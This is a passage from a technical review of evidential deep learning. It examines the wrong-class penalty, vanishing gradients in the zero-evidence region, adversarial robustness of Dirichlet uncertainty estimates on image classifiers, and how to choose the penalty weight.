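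The penalty does not guarantee that evidence falls to zero on a misclassified input. In the example with 99 zeros and one six, a penalty at full weight lowers the best value of e from about 206 to about 68. The network still classifies the six as a 0, and its vacuity rises only to 0.04. The evidence stays high because it reduces the loss on the 99 zeros, and only the six incurs the penalty. To do better on the six, the network would have to learn another feature that separates it from the zeros.

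### Other forms of the penalty

Other methods penalise evidence differently. The table compares five penalties on the same two predictions, with class 1 as the true class.

| Penalty | α = (9, 2, 1) | α = (2, 9, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, labelled class set to 1 | 0.265 | 2.118 |
| KL divergence, labelled class left out | 0.193 | 1.308 |
| Sum of wrong evidence | 1 | 8 |
| Sum of wrong belief masses | 0.083 | 0.667 |
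| Full penalty | 1.769 | 1.769 |

The full penalty is the KL divergence of the whole predicted Dirichlet, including the labelled class, from the uniform one. It is the same size whether the evidence is for the correct class or a wrong one, so only the rest of the loss can favour the correct class. The Posterior Network, another Dirichlet classifier, uses this penalty. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) gives the network's loss as the expected cross-entropy minus the entropy of the predicted Dirichlet. Subtracting this entropy is the same as adding the full penalty, apart from a constant.

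With the expected cross-entropy and a full penalty of weight 1, the loss on a single example is lowest when the labelled class has evidence of exactly 1 and the other classes have none, which is the same update as for one roll of the die. The wrong-class penalty instead lets evidence for the labelled class grow indefinitely.

Prior Networks also train towards a uniform Dirichlet, but only on out-of-distribution examples. For familiar examples, the target is a sharp Dirichlet centred near the labelled class. *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (Davies, Cerutti and colleagues, 2023) compares Prior Networks with the original evidential method and with EDL-GEN, a later version that generates its own out-of-distribution examples. EDL-GEN also penalises evidence for the wrong classes, but it leaves the labelled class out of the Dirichlet instead of setting that class's parameter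 to 1.

The two simplest penalties do not use the KL divergence. One is the sum of wrong evidence, which Shi, Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2020, and the other is the sum of wrong belief masses, eₖ / S, which Pandey and Yu introduced in 2022. *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* compares the gradients of both with that of the original penalty when wrong evidence is very large. The next table gives these gradients for three classes with all the evidence on one wrong class, taken with respect to that class's logit.

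| Penalty | ReLU, evidence 10 | ReLU, evidence 1,000 | Exponential, evidence 10 | Exponential, evidence 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, labelled class set to 1 | 0.15 | 0.002 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Sum of wrong evidence | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Sum of wrong belief masses | 0.02 | 0.000003 | 0.2 | 0.003 |

With ReLU outputs, the original penalty has little effect on the worst mistakes, and softplus behaves almost identically at high evidence. With exponential outputs, the original penalty's gradient levels off near K − 1, which is 2 here. Penalising the sum of wrong evidence works well with ReLU but can make training unstable with exponential outputs, because the gradient is as large as the evidence. The belief penalty never exceeds 1, and its gradient vanishes for all three output functions.

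*Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* concludes that the original penalty is ineffective against very large evidence for the wrong classes when the outputs use ReLU or softplus. The penalty is weak in absolute terms at such high evidence, but the losses are even weaker. At evidence of 1,000 with ReLU, the gradient for the wrong class is 0.001 under the marginal-likelihood loss and about 0.000006 under the squared loss. A network trained with the squared loss therefore depends almost entirely on the penalty to reduce such evidence.

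### A side effect on ambiguous inputs

The penalty also removes evidence that is not misleading. In the earlier example with only two classes, half the labellers read a scrawl as a 1 and half as a 7. If the network outputs evidence for both digits, it is penalised whichever label it is given, because the evidence for the other digit counts as wrong.

When the evidence is evenly split and the penalty has full weight, the best output under the marginal-likelihood loss is no evidence. Under the expected cross-entropy it is about 0.3 for each digit, and under the expected squared error about 0.1. The vacuity is between 0.75 and 1 in all three cases, even if the network has seen a million such scrawls. Without the penalty, the two expected losses were lowest at infinite evidence for the same input. The penalty therefore replaces too much evidence with too little, and vacuity, which is meant to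 measure model uncertainty, now rises with data noise.

Davies and colleagues looked for this effect by training 90 small networks on MNIST and comparing each digit's average uncertainty with its recall, the share of its test images that the network classified correctly. The correlation was −0.9975, so the digits that the networks misclassified most often also had the highest uncertainty. The correlation was weaker for EDL-GEN (−0.49) and Prior Networks (−0.40). On film reviews, a simple classifier given only the Dirichlet strength predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 94% accuracy, the same as the full model.

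Davies and colleagues attribute the strong correlation to the penalty, which reduces evidence wherever classes overlap. The calculation above supports that explanation, but their experiment does not isolate the penalty's effect, because EDL-GEN penalises evidence for the wrong classes too. The other two methods also train on out-of-distribution examples, which Davies and colleagues consider the decisive difference.

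### The original experiments

Sensoy and colleagues compared the complete method, with the squared loss and the penalty, with an ordinary network and five methods for estimating uncertainty. They used LeNet throughout, with more filters and hidden units for the photographs. The table gives accuracy on familiar test images. The three Bayesian networks, listed by abbreviation, differ in how they approximate the posterior over the weights.

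| Method | MNIST (%) | Five CIFAR-10 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network with weight decay | 99.4 | 76 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.5 | 84 |
| Deep ensemble | 99.3 | 79 |
| Bayesian network (FFGU) | 99.1 | 78 |
| Bayesian network (FFLU) | 99.1 | 77 |
| Bayesian network (MNFG) | 99.3 | 84 |
| Evidential network | 99.3 | 83 |

The evidential network was about as accurate as the best alternatives. When Sensoy and colleagues rejected predictions whose vacuity was above a threshold, accuracy on the remaining predictions rose as they lowered the threshold, eventually reaching 100%.

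In their first test on unfamiliar inputs, Sensoy and colleagues showed letters from notMNIST to the networks trained on MNIST digits. In the second, they trained networks on the dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks in CIFAR-10 and tested them on its aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer. Every prediction in these tests is necessarily wrong, so the ideal output is maximum uncertainty. They plotted the distribution of each method's uncertainty, and the evidential network came closest to the maximum in both tests.

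They also tested adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. They made these with the fast gradient sign method, which computes how the loss depends on each pixel and then changes every pixel by a fixed small amount in the direction that increases the loss. On MNIST, dropout had the highest accuracy under attack but remained confident in its wrong answers. The evidential network was less accurate but much less confident when it was wrong. It was also the least overconfident on the five CIFAR-10 classes. They left out the ensemble because its training already included adversarial examples.

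All these comparisons between methods measured uncertainty by the entropy of the mean prediction. Sensoy and colleagues chose entropy for fairness, since the other methods have no vacuity. But entropy depends only on the mean probabilities, so the results show that those probabilities became suitably flat on unfamiliar inputs, not that the Dirichlet strength added anything. They also did not report runs without the penalty, so its contribution is unknown.

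The experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The networks were small, and the gradient sign method is a weak attack by current standards.

### Training with and without the penalty

Pandey and colleagues trained networks with exponential outputs and the marginal-likelihood loss on CIFAR-100, varying only the weight of the penalty, and attacked them with the gradient sign method. Stronger attacks reduced accuracy at every penalty weight. Without the penalty, vacuity stayed low and so did not indicate the errors. With a larger penalty weight, vacuity rose with attack strength, but a strong penalty also reduced accuracy.

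The penalty also made a difference on ordinary test images. Without it, nearly all the CIFAR-100 predictions had low vacuity, whether right or wrong. With it, vacuity varied more widely, and predictions with lower vacuity were more often correct.

Their second case, CodeFormer, has many more classes. This model restores damaged photographs of faces. It represents a face as a 16 × 16 grid and chooses one of 1,024 stored codes for each position, so each code is a class. Pandey and colleagues replaced its softmax with an evidential output. Without the penalty, every vacuity lay between about 0.0015 and 0.005. With 1,024 classes, that means a total evidence of roughly 200,000 to 700,000 for every choice, including the wrong ones. With a penalty weight of only 0.01, accuracy increased as vacuity decreased.

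This would be expected from a loss that barely constrains S. In the speech-command results, too, the expected cross-entropy did far worse without the penalty when clips were ranked by vacuity. The penalty clearly makes vacuity more useful for finding errors in these experiments. This does not show that vacuity measures model uncertainty, since errors also come from data noise. Chen and colleagues argue for dropping the penalty, because it can erase information carried by the amount of evidence.

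### Attacks on the uncertainty itself

The gradient sign method changes the input to make the network predict the wrong label, and any effect on the uncertainty is incidental. Early results with it were also encouraging for regression. In *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019), uncertainty rose steadily as the attack grew stronger, although the paper does not propose evidential regression as a defence against state-of-the-art attacks.

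Kopetzki and colleagues used a stronger attack, projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient steps and keeps the altered input within a fixed distance of the original. They applied it to four Dirichlet methods, including the evidential network. They first used it only to change the predicted label, then tested whether differential entropy could distinguish attacked CIFAR-10 images from the originals. By this measure, the evidential network was no more uncertain about the attacked images than about the originals. Its area under the precision-recall curve was between 42 and 48 at every attack strength, while guessing would score 50.

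Next, they attacked the uncertainty estimate itself. One version altered familiar images to raise their differential entropy, and the other altered unfamiliar images to lower it. The table shows how well the evidential network then separated CIFAR-10 from photographs of house numbers, again measured by the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Attack radius | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
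| Familiar images attacked | 80.3 | 62.4 | 45.4 | 21.7 | 17.9 |
| Unfamiliar images attacked | 80.3 | 58.2 | 46.5 | 34.6 | 28.0 |

The lowest possible score with these two test sets is about 15, which a completely reversed ranking would produce. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.5 corresponds to a typical change of about 0.01 per value, which is hard to see. The other three methods failed in much the same way, so the weakness is not specific to evidential networks. Kopetzki and colleagues give the evidential network's loss as the expected squared error alone, so these results do not show whether the wrong-class penalty would help. But there is little reason to expect much protection from the penalty, because it acts only on the training images, and an attacker can search for nearby inputs on which the network behaves differently.

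Kopetzki and colleagues also tested robustness without relying on a particular attack. They used randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most common result, here "familiar" or "unfamiliar". If the majority is large enough, one can prove that no change to the input within a certain radius would alter the result. With a little noise, the method certified the correct result for 53% of familiar images and 55% of unfamiliar ones. With five times as much noise, the shares were 13% and 94%, because the network classified most images as unfamiliar.

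Adding attacked images to the training data did not solve this. At the higher noise level, the certified share of familiar images fell to 2.4% after training on label attacks and to 1% after training on uncertainty attacks, while nearly all the unfamiliar images passed. Training on images with random noise gave a better balance, with 64% of familiar images and 86% of unfamiliar ones passing. Kopetzki and colleagues still conclude that it is hard to make a model robust on both kinds of image at once.

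### Evidential adversarial training

Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked inputs, is the standard defence against attacks on the predicted label, but the penalty can interfere with it. Pandey and colleagues found that evidential networks trained this way on CIFAR-100 performed poorly on attacked test images at both penalty weights they tried, 0.1 and 1. They attribute this to training examples that fall in the zero-evidence region, where the network cannot learn from them.

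Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, had more success with what they call evidential adversarial training. It keeps the marginal-likelihood loss and the wrong-class penalty on the original images. For each image, it also searches for the small alteration that most changes the Dirichlet parameters, and adds the size of that change to the loss, so the network learns to give similar evidence for an image and its altered version.

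The method measures the change in ln αₖ rather than in αₖ. If an attack changes every ln αₖ by at most ρ, then S changes by a factor of at most exp(ρ) and each mean probability by a factor of at most exp(2ρ). With ρ = 0.1, for example, S can rise by at most 11% and a mean probability by at most 22%. Limiting the change in ln αₖ therefore stabilises both the prediction and its strength. In the paper's tests, average accuracy over original and attacked images was 71.5% with ln αₖ, 67.3% with αₖ and 64.6% with the mean probabilities.

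Sournac and colleagues compared their method with six existing forms of adversarial training under AutoAttack, a strong combination of several attacks. For selective classification, they report the AUGRC, which is the share of all inputs that the model both accepts and gets wrong, averaged over every acceptance rate. Lower values are better. The table shows their method and the two alternatives that were most accurate under attack, on CIFAR-10 with basic data augmentation.

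| Method | Accuracy, original images (%) | Accuracy, attacked images (%) | AUGRC, original images | AUGRC, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES-AWP | 84.9 | 55.9 | 3.6 | 11.3 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0 | 56.2 | 3.5 | 11.3 |
| Evidential adversarial training | 88.2 | 55.4 | 2.2 | 10.7 |

In this setting, the evidential method was more accurate on original images and better at ranking its own errors, but it did not make the classifier harder to fool. A model that misclassifies 45% of the attacked images would have an AUGRC of about 22 if it declined inputs at random and about 10 if it ranked them perfectly, so all three methods ranked attacked images well and the difference between them is modest. Averaged over four types of data augmentation and over original and attacked images, the evidential method's AUGRC was 6.5, compared with 7.7 for TRADES-AWP.

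Sournac and colleagues also removed parts of the method in turn. Replacing the evidential loss and its penalty with ordinary cross-entropy lowered average accuracy from 71.5% to 69.6% and worsened the AUGRC from 6.7 to 7.9, so the evidential part helps. Without the term that aligns original and attacked evidence, average accuracy fell to 20.1%, which they take as evidence that the evidential loss alone is not robust. But an average of 20.1% means that accuracy on the original images was at most about 40%, so this version had failed to learn even the ordinary task. We can infer little from it about how an evidential network with normal training would respond to the attack.

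The training attack did not need to target the evidence. A version trained with an ordinary attack on the label reached 71.3% accuracy and a slightly better AUGRC of 6.4. The benefit seems to come from aligning the evidence, regardless of which attack produces the images.

The main tests used attacks meant to change the predicted label and ranked inputs by the entropy of the mean prediction, as in 2018. An attacker who wants a wrong answer accepted would also try to lower the model's uncertainty, as Kopetzki and colleagues did. It is still unknown whether vacuity from this kind of training would withstand such an attack.

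## Setting the penalty's strength, or leaving it out

Of all the settings, the penalty weight λ most often determines whether an evidential network learns to classify at all. In one CIFAR-100 experiment from *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, the same network reached 76% accuracy with a weight of 0.01 and 3% with a weight of 1. The weights used in practice vary just as widely. Hofman and colleagues' *probly* library uses 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on ImageNet, while Chen and colleagues recommend leaving the penalty out.

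Most of the failures at high penalty weights involve the zero-evidence region, the set of outputs with zero or near-zero evidence for every class. A network learns almost nothing from a labeled training example whose output lies there.

### Why the gradient vanishes

An example changes the network's weights only through the gradient of its loss with respect to the logits. By the chain rule, this gradient is a product of two factors:

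∂L/∂zₖ = ∂L/∂αₖ × deₖ/dzₖ

The first factor is bounded. Under the marginal-likelihood loss it is 1/S − yₖ/αₖ, where yₖ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Every αₖ is at least 1, so the factor lies between −1 and 1/K. Under the expected cross-entropy it is ψ′(S) − yₖψ′(αₖ), whose absolute value never exceeds 1.65. The factor is also bounded under the squared loss.

The second factor is the slope of the output function. For ReLU it is 0 whenever the logit is negative, so the gradient is exactly zero throughout the region. For softplus it is 1 − exp(−eₖ), and for the exponential it is eₖ. Both of these slopes go to zero as the evidence does, and because the first factor is bounded, the gradient goes to zero too. It only approaches zero in these two cases, because no finite logit gives evidence of exactly zero.

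An ordinary softmax classifier avoids this problem because its outputs are exponentials without the added 1. The first factor therefore contains −1/exp(z) for the labelled class, which grows as fast as the second factor shrinks. The product of the two factors is the predicted probability minus 1. The table gives the size of the gradient for the labelled class in a three-class problem, under the marginal-likelihood loss, when all three logits are equal.

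| Logit of every class | ReLU | Softplus | Exponential | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| −4 | 0 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.67 |
| −8 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.67 |

Pandey and colleagues prove that for negative logits the exponential has the largest slope of the three functions, and they recommend it partly for that reason. But its slope is only 1 + exp(z) times that of softplus, a ratio that stays below 2 for negative z and approaches 1 as the logit z falls, so the advantage is small where it is most needed. The exponential's main advantage over softplus is at high evidence, where it lets the loss correct a confident mistake.

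If αₖ = eₖ + c, where c is the added constant, the labelled class's own term in the gradient is −e/(e + c) with exponential outputs. At evidence of 0.01, this is about −0.01 when c is 1 and −0.09 when c is 0.1. A smaller constant, which Chen and colleagues favour for other reasons, therefore narrows the region where this term is close to zero.

### How the penalty moves examples into the region

The wrong-class penalty can push an example into the zero-evidence region but cannot bring it back out. It never raises the evidence for the labelled class, and its gradient contains the same slope deₖ/dzₖ, so the gradient also vanishes in that region.

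A ReLU network might output α = (1, 9, 1) for an image whose true class is class 1. If the logit for class 1 is −1, its gradient is zero because the logit is negative. The only way to reduce the loss on this image is then to remove the evidence for class 2, and the penalty pushes in the same direction. Once the logit for class 2 reaches zero, every gradient is zero, so the network can't learn the correct class from this image.

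The proof covers one example at a time. The network uses the same weights for every example, so training on others may happen to lift this one out again. How often that happens has to be measured by experiment.

Pandey and colleagues removed most of that help by training on only four MNIST images. They used LeNet without dropout, ReLU outputs, the squared loss and no penalty. Accuracy rose from 0 to 50% within a few iterations and stayed there for the rest of the 100. The network classified a 3 and a 6 correctly, while its total evidence for the other two images fell to zero. An ordinary softmax network fitted all four. The loss and ReLU are therefore enough to cause the problem without a penalty, and a penalty makes it more likely.

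ReLU units in hidden layers can stop learning, and the usual remedy is a variant such as leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs. An evidential network can't use this remedy at its output, because it would produce negative evidence.

### Accuracy at different weights

*Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* reports the most complete set of runs. The table gives test accuracy in percent on CIFAR-100, averaged over three runs of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. The first four columns of results use the marginal-likelihood loss, and the last uses the squared loss. The penalty's weight rises to the stated value over the first ten epochs. The softmax version of the network reached 75.7%, and random guessing would give 1%.

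| Penalty weight | ReLU | Softplus | Exponential | Exponential with right-class term | Exponential, squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.7 | 73.9 | 76.3 | 76.3 | 75.7 |
| 0.001 | 61.3 | 74.5 | 76.1 | 76.4 | 43.0 |
| 0.01 | 54.2 | 75.6 | 76.0 | 76.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 20.3 | 75.7 | 72.7 | 74.6 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 37.6 | 2.6 | 68.6 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 62.3 | 1.0 |

Any penalty weight up to 0.01 is safe with the marginal-likelihood loss and either smooth output function, but with the squared loss, even a weight of 0.001 makes the result more than 30 points worse.

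The often-quoted accuracy of about 36% comes from using ReLU with the squared loss and no penalty. Replacing only the ReLU with an exponential raised accuracy to 75.7%, the same as softmax. Softplus with the same loss reached 20%. So the squared loss can learn 100 classes, but only with the right output function and almost no penalty.

Softplus is safer than the exponential at some weights. At a weight of 1, softplus kept 37.6% accuracy while the exponential fell to 2.6%. Under the expected cross-entropy, softplus reached 73.1% and the exponential 37.4%. This is probably because the exponential multiplies the penalty's gradient by the evidence, so the same weight acts more strongly on any wrong class with evidence above 1. The weight should therefore be tuned separately for each output function.

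After training at a weight of 1, the average evidence per class was below 0.01 for all 50,000 training images with ReLU, for 97% with the exponential and for 59% with softplus. Nearly every image in the collapsed networks therefore had a vacuity above 0.99. These counts support the explanation, but they don't prove whether the low evidence or the failure came first, because a network that fails for some other reason would also end up with little evidence.

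Tasks with ten classes tolerate a stronger penalty. On CIFAR-10, with the marginal-likelihood loss and a penalty weight of 1, accuracy was 94.9% for softplus and 94.0% for the exponential, compared with 95.4% for softmax. On MNIST, the same weight raised the ReLU network's accuracy from 97.1% to 98.2%, but a weight of 10 reduced it to 83.2%.

ReLU also fails less consistently than the theory suggests. On CIFAR-10 without a penalty, it reached 95.4% accuracy with the squared loss but only 44% with the marginal likelihood, with a standard deviation of 15 points between runs. The zero-evidence proof applies equally to both losses, so it can't explain the difference. The cause may be that the marginal likelihood's logarithmic loss has larger gradients early in training.

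### Why more classes need a smaller weight

A penalty weight that works for ten classes can fail for a hundred, because the penalty grows stronger relative to the loss as the number of classes, K, increases. Suppose an untrained network with exponential outputs has all its logits at 0, so the evidence for every class is 1. The marginal-likelihood loss then pushes each wrong logit down with a gradient of 1/(2K), while the penalty pushes it down with a gradient that hardly depends on K.

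| Classes | Gradient from the loss | Gradient from the penalty, weight 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.15 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.15 | 290 |

The gradient that raises the labelled logit stays near 0.5 in all three cases, but the penalty pushes down more wrong logits as K grows. To keep the same balance between loss and penalty, λ should be proportional to 1/K. The two weights in *probly* fit this rule exactly, since ImageNet usually has 1,000 classes, a hundred times as many as CIFAR-10.

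The squared loss collapses more easily because its gradient is smaller. With 100 classes and the same starting point, its gradient for the labelled logit is 0.0099, about a fiftieth of the marginal likelihood's 0.495. This fits the table above, where the squared loss had collapsed completely at a penalty weight of 0.01.

The rule is only a starting point, because it describes the first steps of training from scratch. The evidential CodeFormer, the face-restoration model with 1,024 classes, trained at a penalty weight of 1 and, with exponential outputs, still restored faces nearly as well as the original. Its peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of image quality, was 21.5 with exponential outputs, compared with 21.9 with softmax and 6.6 with ReLU.

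### A term for the right class

Pandey and colleagues repair the vanishing gradient by adding a term that acts on the labelled class:

L_right = −u × z_y if z_y < 0, and 0 otherwise

Here u is the vacuity, which training treats as a constant, and z_y is the logit of the labelled class. The term's gradient with respect to z_y is −u. With no evidence, u is 1, so the term raises the labelled logit about as strongly as an ordinary cross-entropy loss would on a badly misclassified example. As evidence accumulates, u falls and the term weakens. In the three-class example with all logits at −4, the marginal-likelihood loss contributes a gradient of −0.012 and the new term −0.98.

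The restriction to negative logits keeps the term from creating false confidence. With exponential outputs, the term stops applying when the evidence for the labelled class reaches 1. In a 100-class problem, that much evidence alone reduces the vacuity only from 1 to 0.99.

In the main comparison on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 55.5% with ReLU, 75.8% with the exponential, and 76.0% with the exponential and the new term. Switching from ReLU to the exponential accounts for 20.3 of the 20.5 points gained. The remaining 0.2 is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.4 for the exponential. Softplus did about as well as the exponential, reaching 75.6% without the new term and 76.1% with it. Pandey and colleagues also designed an output function that is exponential for negative logits and linear for positive ones, and it reached 75.5%.

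The term matters much more when the penalty is strong. At a penalty weight of 1 in the earlier table, the term raised accuracy from 2.6% to 68.6%. It left only 30 of the 50,000 training images with average evidence below 0.01.

The term also helped when there was little training data. Pandey and colleagues adapted a large pretrained image model to CIFAR-100 using five images per class and a penalty weight of 1. Accuracy was 49% with the exponential alone and 77% with the term. The AUROC for detecting photographs of house numbers, scored by the largest mean probability, rose from 0.63 to 0.88. A smaller weight might have achieved much of this without the term. In a similar test on mini-ImageNet, with one training image per class, the exponential network reached 57.1% accuracy without a penalty and 27.4% at a weight of 1. The term raised accuracy at that weight to 54.7%, still below the result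 with no penalty.

The right-class term is therefore best seen as a safeguard against setting λ too high. It makes the exact choice of λ matter less, but adds almost nothing to accuracy when λ is already small.

### Raising the weight gradually

Raising the weight gradually is called annealing. Chen and colleagues compared annealing with a fixed weight on CIFAR-10, using softplus outputs and the squared loss. Accuracy was 88.5% when the weight rose to 1 over the first ten of 200 epochs, and 75.0% when it was 1 from the start. For their modified version, with a tuned constant and no variance part, the two figures were 90.1% and 13.1%, the latter barely above the 10% expected from guessing.

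The ten-epoch schedule does not protect every network, as the collapses on CIFAR-100 show. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, use a slower one, although the paper's main proposal is to avoid evidential training altogether. Their weight in epoch t of T is

λ = (λ₀ / K) × (t / T)

The penalty's weight rises throughout training and ends at λ₀/K, where K is the number of classes. With 100 classes and λ₀ = 1, the weight is 0.005 halfway through training and 0.01 at the end.

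They apply this schedule to the full penalty, which also acts on evidence for the labelled class, so its strength needs even more care. With the squared loss, 100 classes and a weight of 1, the total loss on a single example is lowest when the labelled class has evidence of about 0.012 and a mean probability of 1.01%, compared with 1% for a uniform guess. With a weight of 0.01, the loss is lowest at evidence of about 43 and a mean probability of about 31%, so the network can still learn to favour the labelled class.

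Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki illustrate the failure with two models that differ only in their annealing, in a setting with many classes and little data. The model with sufficient annealing improved steadily in accuracy, and its Dirichlet strength stayed bounded. The other model's accuracy fell to chance and its mean prediction became uniform, as expected from the calculation.

They also report that the Dirichlet strength grew without limit in the failed model, and they think the network was lowering its loss by raising the evidence for all classes equally. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the loss they state. With 100 classes, raising the evidence for every class from 0 to 9 lowers the squared loss by 0.009 and raises the full penalty by 76. This would reduce the total loss only if the penalty's weight were close to zero, so the growth in strength probably has another cause.

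### The case for dropping the penalty

Chen and colleagues object to the penalty's purpose as well as its side effects. Sensoy and colleagues meant it for images the network cannot classify correctly, but minimizing it requires zero evidence for every wrong class on every training image, including those the network classifies correctly.

Chen and colleagues consider this wrong for hard examples. A badly written 3 may look partly like an 8, and a cat may look somewhat like a dog. A careful human would find some evidence for the 8 or the dog, and a network should be allowed to as well, because evidence for a wrong class is partly correct when the classes share visual features. The earlier calculation for ambiguous scrawls supports their view, since the penalty removed nearly all the evidence for both digits.

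They measured the effect on CIFAR-10 by running the original method with and without the penalty and averaging the evidence over test images in each case. The unfamiliar images came from other datasets.

| | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the true class | 283 | 1,123 |
| Evidence for all other classes | 1.7 | 49 |
| True class's share of the evidence | 99.4% | 95.8% |
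| Total evidence on unfamiliar images | 29 | 471 |

Chen and colleagues interpret the higher share as a substantial increase in overconfidence. The predicted probability differs from the share of the evidence because each class also receives the added 1. At these average values, the mean probability of the true class is 96.4% with the penalty and 95.1% without it, a much smaller difference than between the shares. Chen and colleagues also report that networks with the penalty gave almost no evidence to a substantial number of familiar images. This excessive uncertainty would be expected if the penalty had pushed similar training images towards the zero-evidence region.

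The penalty is one of three settings that they call nonessential, along with the fixed constant of 1 and the variance part of the squared loss. In the ablation, they remove these settings in every combination. They rank images by vacuity and again measure the ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over six collections of unfamiliar images.

| Change to the original method | Accuracy (%) | Ranking score |
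|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5 | 82.3 |
| Constant tuned | 89.3 | 83.8 |
| Variance dropped | 88.3 | 82.4 |
| Penalty dropped | 90.2 | 84.5 |
| Constant tuned, variance dropped | 90.1 | 83.7 |
| Constant tuned, penalty dropped | 90.3 | 84.5 |
| Variance and penalty dropped | 90.2 | 85.1 |
| All three | 90.1 | 85.5 |

Dropping the penalty is the most useful single change, raising the average score by 2.2 points. Dropping the variance part doesn't help while the penalty remains. The last two rows are practically equal, given standard deviations of about one to two points across runs, so it is doubtful that tuning the constant helps once the penalty and the variance part are gone. Removing only the penalty improved the score by 5.7 points on house numbers and 4.7 on pictures of places, but lowered it by 1.9 on food and 0.9 on faces.

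After all three changes, the model is close to an ordinary classifier. Unlike softmax, it uses softplus instead of the exponential and adds a constant to each class. Under the squared loss, softmax had a ranking score of 81.3. Softplus alone raised this to 83.5, the constant alone to 82.4, and both together to 85.5. Chen and colleagues conclude that these two features are the essential part of evidential learning, because they preserve information about the logits' size that softmax discards.

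They call the total constant Kc the prior weight. In the earlier example with ten classes and evidence of 40 for one of them, lowering c from 1 to 0.1 raises the predicted probability from 0.82 to 0.98. Varying c between 0.02 and 1.3 changed the ranking score by nearly two points. But the best value is hard to predict. In six experiments with few training images, the values they selected for the version without a penalty ranged from 0.1 to 1.2, with no clear relation to the number of classes or images.

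Their preference for softplus conflicts with the advice to use the exponential. *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* reports an AUROC of 0.88 for the exponential and 0.81 for softplus in distinguishing familiar data (CIFAR-100) from unfamiliar data (house numbers). The two comparisons use different losses, datasets and penalties, so neither function is clearly better for ranking. Both papers find ReLU the worst or least reliable of the three.

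### Where the penalty still helps

The ablation compares using no penalty with using one whose weight rises to 1. Chen and colleagues also tested fixed weights, using the original method on CIFAR-10, and these results make the case against the penalty look weaker.

| Fixed penalty weight | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 90.2 | 90.1 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 89.5 | 75.0 | 32.5 |
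| Ranking score | 84.5 | 84.8 | 82.8 | 82.9 | 82.9 | 76.1 | 46.5 |

A penalty weight of 0.001 does no harm, and weights from 0.01 to 0.5 lower the ranking score by less than two points. The evidence is therefore mainly against strong penalties. For the modified version, a weight of 0.001 lowered the score by one point, which is within the variation between runs.

A ranking score also does not depend on the absolute size of the vacuity. At the average evidence given in the previous section, the vacuity of an unfamiliar image is 0.26 with the penalty and 0.02 without it. For familiar images, the values are 0.03 and 0.01. Without the penalty, a user who expected vacuity near 1 to signal high uncertainty would almost never see such a value. The ranking may still be good, but the user has to set any threshold from data.

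Another reason to keep a penalty is that it can help with noisy images. Chen and colleagues added random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images and compared their modified method with and without the penalty. At the highest noise level, the ranking score for detecting noisy images was 93.5 with the penalty and 89.8 without it. Accuracy was about one point higher with the penalty at most noise levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that the penalty limits the size of the outputs and so reduces overfitting, much as weight decay does. The results were mixed on tasks with few training images, and the two versions performed almost equally on video clips.

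Whether the penalty is needed also depends on the loss. In the speech-command experiment by Hayta and colleagues, vacuity was useful under the expected cross-entropy only with the penalty, while the plug-in cross-entropy did as well with only weight decay. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' claim that a plug-in loss can work without the penalty.

### Weighting by Fisher information

Another way to handle hard examples is to change how strongly the loss acts on each class, as Deng, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2023) do in *Uncertainty Estimation by Fisher Information-based Evidential Deep Learning*. Fisher information measures how much an observation reveals about a distribution's parameters. For a Dirichlet, the entry for class k is ψ′(αₖ) − ψ′(S). The first term falls from 1.64 when the class has no evidence to 0.095 at evidence of 10 and 0.010 at evidence of 100.

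According to Chen and colleagues, the weighting lets a class with more evidence have a larger variance, which makes the predictions less extreme. Training can then focus on classes with little evidence. The method keeps the wrong-class penalty, so the user still has to choose λ.

In Chen and colleagues' tests, the weighting did little on CIFAR-10. Its average ranking score was 82.0, against 82.3 for the original method, although it improved the score on house numbers from 82.3 to 85.0. It helped much more with few training images, raising accuracy from 69.3% to 78.6% on a task with ten classes and 20 images of each. Tuning the constant and dropping the variance part, while keeping the penalty, gave 79.8%, so these simpler changes did at least as well there.

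### Choosing a weight

These results support a fairly simple procedure:

1. Train a softmax network as a baseline, then an evidential one with the same layers and no penalty. Use the marginal-likelihood loss with softplus or exponential outputs. If accuracy is more than a point or two below the baseline, fix this before adding a penalty.
2. Add the penalty at about 1/K, and also try weights ten times smaller and ten times larger. Raise each one gradually over at least ten epochs, or over the whole of training if there are many classes.
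3. Discard any weight that clearly reduces accuracy on held-out data. Among the rest, choose by selective classification, using the same uncertainty score that the finished system will use.
4. Repeat the best setting with several random seeds, and keep the version without a penalty if it does equally well.

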